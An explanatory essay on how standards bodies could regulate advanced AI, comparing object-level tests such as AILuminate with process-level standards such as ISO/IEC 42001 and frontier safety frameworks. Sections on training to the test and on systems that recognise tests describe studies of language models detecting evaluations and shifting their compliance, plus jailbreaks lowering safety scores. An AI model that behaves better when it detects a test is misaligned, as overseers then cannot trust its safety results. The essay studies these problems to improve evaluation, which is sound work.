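# Designing technical standards bodies for advanced AI: process-level and object-level standards

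## What standards bodies do and what advanced AI asks of them

A technical standard is a written document that sets out how to make, test or manage something, so that people who never meet can do it the same way. Standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers, the signals that connect a laptop to Wi-Fi and the safety checks on medical equipment. Private organisations write most standards, both in the United States and internationally, through committees of engineers and other specialists. Nobody has to follow a standard until a law, a regulator or a customer demands it. Committees have been writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2016. It is an open question whether those committees suit the most capable AI systems or whether such systems need their own standards body. The answer depends on what the standards should require, who writes and pays for them, how often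 they change, and who checks that companies comply.

The United States government defines standards broadly in Circular A-119, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructions on standards, revised in January 2016. A standard can be a rule, guideline or characteristic for a product, a production method or related management practices, provided that people use it commonly and repeatedly (OMB, 2020). Definitions of terms and test methods also count. The definition excludes institutional codes of ethics, which rules out much of what companies and professional societies have published about AI. A principle such as "avoid harm" is not a standard in this sense, but a document that specifies how to test for a particular harm would be.

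Most international standards exist to make things work together. Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why safety standards need more support. A phone is more useful the more phones it can call, so every maker wants to follow the common protocol and nobody has to police it. But a company that skips a safety precaution saves money while other people bear the harm, as with pollution, so each company does best by leaving the precautions to its rivals (game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma). Cihon therefore separates "network standards", which spread by themselves, from "enforced standards", which need a second institution to make compliance worthwhile, such as an auditor who issues certificates or a regulator who imposes fines.

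The distinction is somewhat unclear in practice. ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, protects people outside the company that adopts it, but good security practice also helps the company win business. Because of this, firms in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for the standard in 2017. Cihon expected no such commercial incentive for safety in basic AI research, which is far removed from anything a customer buys.

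### From practice to law

In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI governance researchers O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung described how standards usually develop in the United States. Industry experts converge informally on a practice, a private body turns it into a standard, and a government that wants to regulate writes the standard into law. International bodies try to align the result across countries. For example, industry experts have already converged informally on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before release. Under this procedure, a private body would next write a standard for such testing, which a government could then write into law and international bodies could try to align across countries.

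At first, companies and government institutes each ran such tests in their own way. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that by mid-2024 the British institute had tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act autonomously in ways that people would struggle to control. It had also tested whether users could get round the models' safeguards. The institute published its testing software, Inspect, so that others could run tests in the same way.

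Two American organisations work at this early stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, publishes guidance on AI but does not regulate. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, works with developers on testing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry association where frontier developers compare safety practices.

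Today, two developers can both claim to test for biological risk while running quite different tests and putting different amounts of effort into them. A standard would have to specify which capabilities to test, how much effort to put into testing and what to record. It may be too early to standardise some of this. According to Araujo and colleagues, NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards described shared testing methods as urgent and ready for standardisation, but listed red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, among the methods that might need further work first.

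The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its publications include the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Its members are national delegations with equal votes. American experts take part in it through the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), whose AI committee mirrors SC 42 and admits anyone in the country with a material stake in the work. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the bodies that write American standards and represents the United States at ISO. *Revision to Federal Agency Guidance on Standardization* (Bhatia, 2016) calls ANSI the coordinator of the country's voluntary standards system.

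In the example, a national delegation would propose a standard on dangerous-capability testing. If enough members agreed to take it on, they would nominate experts to a working group, which would write a draft. National committees would send comments, the group would revise, and the delegations would vote. Consensus means general agreement, so a few members may still object. According to Cihon, committees often reach consensus through small changes of wording, and anyone who wants a change generally has to give a technical reason. This requirement keeps out some of the politics but by no means all, since a text may have several technically sound versions that suit different companies.

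An outside organisation with the right status can also send SC 42's parent committee a finished specification for a vote, and by 2019 more than a hundred standards had come through this route. A new AI standards body could therefore write a specification quickly on its own, try it out, and later submit it through ISO.

The finished standard is still voluntary. Suppose Congress then gives a federal agency power over frontier models. OMB requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless doing so would conflict with the law or be "impractical". The "impractical" exception is broad and covers any standard that would fail to serve the agency's regulatory needs. An agency that writes its own standard instead must report its reasons. The private standard therefore has an initial advantage, but the agency can reject it if it thinks the standard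 is too weak.

If the agency accepts the standard, it can incorporate it by reference, naming it in the regulation instead of reprinting it. For a final rule, the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires the agency to request approval from the Office of the Federal Register at least 20 working days before submitting the rule for publication. The agency must also summarise the standard and explain how to obtain it in the rule's preamble, and file a copy. Only published material qualifies, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) the people affected by the rule must be able to obtain and use it. The law then treats the standard as though it had been printed in full in the Federal Register, the government's official journal; Counsel Stack's *1 CFR § 51.1* (2022) reproduces the provision. A developer that skipped a test required by the standard would then be breaking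 a federal rule, although a private committee wrote the standard.

In the European Union, by contrast, the legislature first passes a law in general terms, here the AI Act of 2024, and the European Commission then asks the European standards organisations to supply the detail. JTC 21, a joint committee of two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC, does this work for the AI Act. When the Commission accepts a finished text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the text becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may comply by other means, but then it has to prove that it complies. For general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists.

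Whether the standard or the law comes first matters in practice for a new body. In the United States, the body can publish a standard first and hope that a legislator or agency uses it. In Europe, companies may face a legal deadline before the committee has finished the standard, and the AI Act's standards have run late.

### The 2022 proposal

O'Keefe and colleagues claimed that privately written standards are one of the main sources of mandatory safety measures and will probably remain so, though they did not claim that this is the best way to regulate a technology. If that is right, somebody has to turn good safety practice for advanced AI into standards before lawmakers look for a text to adopt. O'Keefe and colleagues suspected that the existing bodies would not do this by default. People worried about the most powerful future systems had few seats on the committees, it was unclear whether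 the committees' procedures suited such systems, and building an alternative would take several years.

The three authors only suspected this, and they asked for a proper study of the existing bodies before anyone built a new one. Evidence from before and after their post gives the suspicion some support. In 2019 Cihon found that, of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft took part in the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none took part in the British one. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) found that standards bodies had spent most of their effort on vocabulary and on AI in general, and little on frontier systems. SC 42 also responds to market need, as expressed in its members' approved proposals, rather than setting its own agenda. It typically revises a standard every five years, though it can reopen one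 at any time. None of this proves that a new body would do better, since developers who stayed away from the old committees might also stay away from a new one.

The proposal lists seven features of an ideal body:

1. Focus. The body deals with the safety of transformative AI and nothing else, and its bylaws and leadership keep it to that.
2. Free access. Anyone can read, use and criticise the standards without paying, in several languages.
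3. Rapid updating. The body can start or revise a standard very quickly.
4. Calibrated claims about safety. The body states how far a standard, properly applied, reduces the worst risks.
5. Layered standards. Some requirements apply to the AI system, others to the organisation that builds it.
6. Low implementation cost. The body publishes how-to guides, for example, alongside its standards.
7. ANSI accreditation, for credibility and legitimacy.

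Layering depends on distinguishing object-level standards from process-level ones. An object-level standard is a requirement on the AI system or its safeguards, such as a rule that a model must refuse at least 99 percent of a fixed set of requests for help making a nerve agent. A process-level standard is a requirement on how the developer finds, judges and deals with risks, such as a rule that a named executive must review the results of dangerous-capability tests and record a decision before release. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted both because they feared box-ticking. Under their scheme, a developer would have to make extensive, good-faith efforts to find and fix safety problems, and could not conclude that its system was safe merely because it had met every object-level requirement.

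The post gives each feature a line or two and does not discuss who would pay for the body. Some of the features also conflict. Accreditation requires a body to hear objections and appeals, but rapid updating leaves little time for that. In a footnote, the post acknowledges the worry that such procedures could cause distraction, obfuscation or delay, and expresses hope that a new body could satisfy them faster than most existing bodies do.

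They listed five drawbacks of private standards in general. Industry employees fill many of the seats, which raises the risk that companies write rules to suit themselves. Standardisation favours uniformity over experimentation and competition between approaches. The process is slow and bureaucratic, though less so than many government procedures. Private organisations are less accountable to the public than legislatures are. The standards also often cost hundreds of dollars each, although people can view those incorporated into US regulations for free.

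The seven features deal with some of these drawbacks better than others. Free access and rapid updating directly address two of them. ANSI accreditation partly addresses the risk of capture and the lack of public accountability, because it requires open and balanced participation. None of the features deals with the preference for uniformity, and a narrowly focused body whose leaders share one view of the risks could well strengthen that preference. This seems a real problem in a field where experts still disagree about which safety methods work.

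### Moving the leaders

In a comment replying to O'Keefe and colleagues, Cihon welcomed the proposal but objected that standards spread practices from the leading organisations that develop them to everyone else, and that it is "difficult for them to influence the vanguard". His 2019 report gives the example of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that had reached 171 countries by 2017. It was notable for spreading good practice to middling firms that did not compete on their environmental record, but it did not solve the larger environmental problems. Cihon warned against expecting standards to be a complete solution for AI.

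The newest and most capable AI models come from the leading developers, and so do any dangers that appear first in those models. An ordinary standards body would be well suited to AI if the main danger came from careless followers instead. Followers do give some cause for concern. Cihon pointed in 2019 to numerous laboratories with ambitions to build advanced AI and no attention to safety, and followers may later reach the capabilities that leaders have today. But a committee that copies the leaders' current practice into a standard requires nothing new of the leaders. At most, it makes retreat harder, since a company that wants to drop an expensive test must then depart from a public text it had accepted. This is useful, but much less than most people expect from a safety standard.

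To change what leading companies do, a standards body would have to require more than they already do. It would need some knowledge from outside those companies, which is one reason to involve government institutes that run their own tests. It would also need outside pressure on the companies, because a leading company gains little from being certified for what it already does and has strong reason to resist a requirement that slows it down. Legal pressure on one leader can spread to others. After the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face similar rules.

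Cihon thought the difficulty could be overcome and saw it as a reason to consider a dedicated body whose members care about the problem. Another commenter on the post was more sceptical, and argued that a safe developer will have to go beyond any standard anyway, so compliance becomes a distraction. The commenter added that the burden may slow responsible companies while the least responsible one ignores the standard and wins the race. This second objection is strongest against voluntary standards, because a binding rule with inspections would apply to the irresponsible company too, at least within the jurisdiction that enforces it.

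The first half is harder to answer, because a committee cannot write down a solution that nobody has found. It can still require a developer to search for dangers, report them and hold back a release until someone has dealt with them, even before anyone knows which technical measures work. Requirements on the system itself are only possible once someone knows what a safe system looks like, or at least which test would reveal an unsafe one.

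## Object-level standards: requirements on the AI system

The earlier example of a rule on nerve-agent requests starts with a property the system should have, which is that it gives no help with chemical weapons. A test method lets an assessor measure this property by specifying which requests to send, how often to send them, what software to use around the model, and who judges the answers. A threshold, here 99 percent, separates a pass from a fail. The last part is a decision that follows from the result, such as barring the developer from releasing a model that fails. The example doesn't specify this decision, so failing the test has no set consequence.

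AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, specifies the first three parts in detail. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. A written document defines 12 hazards, from violent crime to indiscriminate weapons, and explains which answers count as violations. Testers send prompts to a chatbot one at a time. There were more than 24,000 prompts at launch, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). A group of language models adapted by MLCommons judges the answers, and people check a small percentage of them. The chatbot gets a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. No decision follows from the grade, so a company can keep selling a chatbot rated Poor.

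Object-level requirements can prescribe either a measure or a result. "Every public model must run behind a filter that screens conversations for chemical weapons" is a design requirement. "At most one in a thousand requests for help with a chemical weapon may yield usable instructions" is a performance requirement. The developer can meet the performance requirement with a filter, by training the model to refuse, by leaving the relevant chemistry out of the training data, or in some way nobody has thought of yet.

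If a design requirement calls for a particular filter, an assessor can check compliance fairly easily by looking for it. But the filter may work badly, and a developer that found a better measure would still have to install the filter. While the best safety methods are still disputed, performance requirements seem the better default for advanced AI. Their drawback is that their effectiveness depends on the quality of the test.

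### Current work on testing standards

SC 42, the international AI committee, is writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series of documents on testing. Part 8 covers systems that take a text prompt and return text, such as chatbots. Singapore proposed it, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard for testing generative AI. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the project's entry at the German standards body DIN, dates its start to September 12, 2025. In June 2026, ISO listed it as an approved work item for which a working group had prepared a draft. It will be a technical specification, a type of ISO document for subjects that are still developing.

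Part 8 covers both benchmarking, in which testers compare results with a target fixed beforehand, and red-teaming, in which they devise new attacks as they go along. The proposal, which the British standards body BSI published as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, would set qualitative objectives for a good assessment but exclude quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. One assessor could presumably follow the specification with 300 prompts and another with 30,000. The specification will therefore standardise the test method in outline and leave the threshold and the decision to others.

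The editor of Part 8 is James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models the risks of advanced AI. According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), he also leads a preliminary SC 42 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. His role shows that people concerned about advanced AI can join the committees and do some of the drafting, though one editor doesn't refute O'Keefe and colleagues' worry about who sits on them.

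MLCommons wants to supply the metrics that ISO leaves out. It says ISO should set broad objectives by consensus, and benchmark organisations like MLCommons should translate them into metrics that can change as fast as the technology. Parts 2 and 3 of the testing series cite its benchmarks as examples, which doesn't oblige anyone to run them. MLCommons is also contributing to Part 8 and to ISO/IEC 42003, the guidance on implementing the AI management standard. MLCommons (2026) has announced a Global Assurance Program whose backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers will be able to run practice and official tests before a release, and a risk label will summarise the results for non-specialists. MLCommons benefits when standards cite its benchmarks, and Google and Microsoft sell the kind of system it grades.

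### The case for testing the system

The main advantage of an object-level standard is that a company can't satisfy it with documents. MLCommons makes this point about ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for procedures and governance but includes no metrics to show that a model stays within acceptable risk. A developer could keep thorough records of its safety meetings and still have a model that explains how to make nerve agents. An assessor would discover this by testing the model with such requests.

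The results are also comparable if everyone runs the same test in the same way. A buyer comparing two chatbots, or a regulator comparing this year's model with last year's, needs a common measure. BSI's proposal describes current methods for assessing quality and safety as fragmented, and reports that industry, including model developers, is increasingly asking for standard ones.

Once the test exists, running it costs very little compared with building one of the most capable models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the prices of twelve complete runs of a difficult benchmark on such a model, and the most expensive was just under $50,000. At that price, an outsider who doubts a result can repeat the test. Writing good test items costs far more, as OpenAI found.

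MLCommons points to the New Car Assessment Program, in which testers crash cars and publish star ratings. MLCommons reports that the share of cars with five stars in one large market rose from negligible to more than 86 percent over several decades. This suggests that public grades can change an industry without a ban, although MLCommons doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of new safety laws, and manufacturers may have designed partly for the particular crashes in the test.

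### What a pass proves

Suppose an assessor sends a model 300 requests for help with a nerve agent, and the model refuses every one. The model could still fail on a later request. If it fails with probability p on each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n requests is (1 − p)^n. The assessor can rule out a failure rate only if that rate would make a clean result unlikely, and statisticians usually use a threshold of 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 300 refusals therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent.

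If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. A model that fails 1 percent of the time would still pass all 300 runs in about one test out of twenty. Over a million requests of the same kind, that model would fail about 10,000 times. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the assessor would need three million runs without a failure.

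A determined attacker can also try many times. If the system fails 1 percent of the time and attempts are independent, someone who asks a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one failure. This matters much more for weapons, where one good answer may be enough, than for rude replies.

The formula gives a system with no violations on 24,000 independent prompts an upper bound of about 125 failures in a million. If the prompts were evenly spread over the 12 hazards, each would have 2,000, and the bound for weapons alone would rise to 1,500 in a million. The true bound is probably weaker still, because similar prompts aren't independent. A model that refuses one will tend to refuse its paraphrases. Statistical methods such as generalised linear mixed models can account for this clustering. NIST applied them to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, and in many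 cases this approach measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The other assumption behind the 3/n bound is that the test runs resemble real use. If real users write longer conversations, use another language or disguise what they want, the bound no longer holds, and statistics can't fix that. AILuminate's first version consisted of single questions in English, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect hazards that emerge over a long conversation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models had Good or Very Good AILuminate ratings under standard use, but safety fell for every model tested when testers added jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

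Testing practice is least settled for the cases that are hardest to imitate. A best-practice document on evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testing institutes, leaves out red-teaming and tests of AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. It refers readers elsewhere for the extra problems that agents raise.

An organisation can build its own test to reflect more closely how it uses an AI system. In August 2026, NIST published a draft framework for building such tests, which ANSI (2026) describes as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital that tests a chatbot on its own patients' questions will learn more about its own risks, but nobody else will be able to compare the result with theirs. A standards body therefore has to choose how much comparability to give up.

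### Faulty items and hidden settings

Even a realistic test can grade answers incorrectly. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used to report progress. Each problem comes from a real fix to open-source software, and a model passes if its own fix satisfies automatic checks. OpenAI chose the 500 problems after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

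OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected repairs that worked. These tests unintentionally turned a performance requirement into a design requirement. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered work that the problem hadn't asked for.

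Those faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. A flawless programmer who did not know the official solutions might therefore have scored no higher than about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. A standard that required 90 percent would have failed competent systems and might have passed one that had memorised the answers.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged that 9.4 percent of the tasks had checks so thin that incomplete work could pass. For a safety standard, accepting incomplete work is a worse error than rejecting correct work. The first audit was unlikely to find this error because it looked only at problems that the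 model often failed. By the time of the second audit, frontier models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. At that pace, there is little time to discover that a test is faulty before it also becomes too easy.

OpenAI's own products compete on the tests it audited, so it has some reason to look for faults that lower its scores. Still, it published examples that others can check, and it had recommended both benchmarks itself. The episode suggests that a standards body should pay for independent reviews of its test items for as long as they are in use, and expect to withdraw some of them. OpenAI also now favours tasks that experienced engineers write specifically for testing, because old repairs and their checks were not written as test items.

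Even on a sound set of test items, the same model can score very differently depending on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 percent, at a lower cost, with an adapter that kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, well above its best result with the standard harness.

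OpenAI had complained about the standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on the same kinds of memory raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games, and argues that testers should use the settings that customers get. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had made an unfair comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent without it.

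Both sides have a point, because they want to know different things. A common harness is better for ranking models, but a test of dangerous capabilities should use the strongest set-up a determined user could build, because a weak one makes the model look safer than it is. If a standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 percent on such a test, a gap like Astra's would mean that the same model needed them under one harness but not under another. The standard therefore has to specify the harness as well as the questions.

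ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. A broader remedy is to specify what every test report must disclose. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. A NIST draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers similar questions, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. Disclosure lets readers see when two numbers came from different tests, though it doesn't fix a poor set-up.

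### Training to the test

OpenAI's first audit also looked for signs that models had been trained on the answers. The researchers used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 rounds per problem. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the checks required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

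This could have happened without cheating, because the problems and repairs were on the public internet, where developers collect training data. But a standard gives developers a motive to train on test material deliberately. For example, a company could train its model to refuse the 300 published requests about nerve agents while it still answers similar requests that aren't on the list.

The usual reply is a held-out test. AILuminate has practice prompts that developers may use and hidden prompts for the official grade. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that developers get no advance access to the hidden prompts or to the model that judges the answers. In July 2026, NIST started a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data in a closed environment, as ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026)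 describes. Its first tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety rather than the safety of AI models, but held-out safety tests could use the same design.

Keeping test items secret has limits. When an assessor tests a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer receives every question and could keep a copy, so the assessor needs to replace the items regularly or have a contract that forbids their use. Secret items are also hard to reconcile with the demand that anyone should be able to read and criticise a standard. And a developer can train a model for the style of a test without seeing the items, especially if it has plenty of practice questions.

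### Systems that recognise the test

The best-known case of a product behaving differently under test is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Keeping the test items secret would not have helped, because the software only had to detect that a test was taking place. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

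Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose, but a language model might acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a lot of writing about AI tests and many tests look alike. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests by asking each to classify 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

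These figures show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues regard them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. There is some evidence that models also distinguish test prompts from real ones without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, simple classifiers could separate the two from the model's internal activity.

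The evidence is mixed on whether models act on the difference. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when the introduction said a grader would assess the answer, which fits the Volkswagen pattern. But it fell further, to 12.2 percent, when the introduction said the situation was real. Presenting the request as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B.

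So these models didn't simply behave better in tests than in real use. They were also fairly small, and some recognised only the format of a benchmark. When Nayan and colleagues separated the format of a prompt from its purpose, the best score for telling tests from real use was 62 percent. Frontier models may well behave differently. But the fact that a change of framing can alter the answers is already a problem for a standard, because the 3/n bound then applies only to the framing used in the test.

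Li and colleagues recommend measuring how easily models recognise a test as a test and reporting this beside the safety result. This takes little extra effort because their software works with any test written for Inspect, the British institute's testing program. An assessor could then give less weight to a clean result on a test that every model recognises. The score does not correct the safety result, so a committee would still have to decide how much less weight to give it.

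Another remedy is to make tests from real conversations. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real exchange, removing the last answer and letting the new model write its own. When Li and colleagues tried this, traces of the original model persisted even after they replaced the last nine messages. All the models they tested also rated Claude's conversations as more realistic than those of its competitors. A test built from one company's records may therefore seem more realistic than one built from another's for reasons unrelated to its content.

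The nearest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road would be to count a model's failures in use after release. When the model runs on the developer's computers, only the developer has records of those failures.

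## Process-level standards: requirements on the developer

A standard can require a developer to collect records of its models' failures after release, study them and act on what it finds. Such rules apply to the company, so they stay in force when it replaces a model. The best-known set for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) notes that people sometimes regard ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion documents as the committee's flagship products, though SC 42 has dozens of others.

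### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

A chatbot developer that adopts the standard first decides which activities and products its management system will cover. The developer chooses this scope itself, so it could include the chatbot but leave out unreleased research models. Senior managers then issue an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and provide staff and money.

For the risk assessment, which comes next, the developer sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, lists what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and how harmful each event would be. It also has to assess the effects on individuals and society. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, describe the grid that manufacturers in older industries use to rate hazards. In their example, severity runs from negligible to significant, which includes death, and likelihood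 runs from unlikely to very likely. The manufacturer places each hazard in a cell, and its policy on acceptable risk determines which cells require action. An AI developer might rate "the chatbot helps someone make a nerve agent" as significant in severity and unlikely to happen.

A coarse grid works poorly for extreme risks. A one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-million chance may both count as unlikely, and an attack that kills ten people falls in the same row as one that kills a million. A company can use numerical estimates instead, but it needs some basis for them.

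The company then chooses controls, or measures to reduce the risks. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 of them, such as keeping event logs, documenting data and letting staff report concerns. The company may leave out controls it considers unnecessary and add its own, but it must record its reasons in a "statement of applicability". A designated manager must also accept any remaining risk.

Once the system is running, the company monitors whether the controls work. Internal auditors check at planned intervals whether staff follow the standard and the company's own rules, and senior managers review the results. Suppose an auditor finds that a team released an update without the chemical-weapons tests that the company's procedure requires. The company has to deal with the lapse, find its cause, look for similar lapses elsewhere and later check that the remedy worked. If the cause was that the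 procedure covered new models but never mentioned updates, the company corrects the procedure, and the cycle of assessment, audit and review continues.

### What an auditor can conclude

A company can also ask an outside auditor to certify its management system. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and inspects a sample of records. The audit can show that, within the chosen scope, the company assessed its risks by a defined method, made someone responsible for the controls and corrected the lapses it found. In the example, the certificate would be fair evidence that the company has a working procedure for testing updates.

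The certificate would not be evidence that the chatbot is safe, because the standard lacks the metrics that MLCommons wants to supply. An auditor can fault a company for having no criteria for acceptable risk or for ignoring its own, but the standard has no numerical threshold for judging whether those criteria are too lax. If the research models are outside the scope, the certificate doesn't cover them.

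SC 42 is also developing a document on conformity assessment schemes for AI (ISO/IEC 42007). NIST contributes to this work, though NIST lists conformity assessment among the subjects that need more scientific work before standardisation.

### Safety frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001 suits a bank that uses a chatbot as well as it suits the company that trained the chatbot, and it doesn't single out any particular catastrophe. Frontier developers have written more specific rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Developers began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four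 more joined them later. By August 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

A framework is in effect a process-level standard that one company writes for itself. Its central elements are if-then rules. Meta's 2025 framework, for instance, linked its risk thresholds to three possible outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Such rules specify what the company should do at a given level of risk, which a benchmark such as AILuminate does not. But the company can change its rules without any outsider's agreement.

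Legislators have started to build on the frameworks anyway. By August 2026, three American states had enacted laws on them, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses what twelve of the frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A standards body could turn criteria like these into requirements, but it would have to defend the weights.

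A published framework is also easy to produce. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides a model text for a hypothetical developer, with sample wording and placeholders, that anyone may copy. It draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and would probably help a new developer write a better policy. But a reader can't tell from the finished document whether the company does any of the work it describes.

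### Comparing the frameworks with international standards

The Frontier Model Forum sees the twelve published frameworks as a sign of growing agreement among developers. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an October memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that developers agree mostly on the outline. It compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with four documents: ISO 31000 on general risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety, and ISO 14971 on medical devices. It excluded ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of that standard. The comparison used only published texts, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they disclose.

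The international standards describe how to search for risks, but most of the companies' frameworks start from a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and give little guidance on how to find dangers that aren't on it. OpenAI's 2025 framework included a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's criteria were similar but did not require the risk to be measurable. Requiring measurability keeps a framework practical, but it excludes dangers that nobody can test for yet. OpenAI kept a separate list of research topics for capabilities that did not meet its criteria.

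The two groups of documents also differ on thresholds. In aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. This threshold defines a level of risk because it combines a consequence with a frequency. The frameworks' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, for example that it could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The frameworks rarely explain how much more likely an attack then becomes, or why the company set the threshold at that point. It is also unclear whether two thresholds on the same tier, one for weapons and one for automated AI research, represent similar levels of risk.

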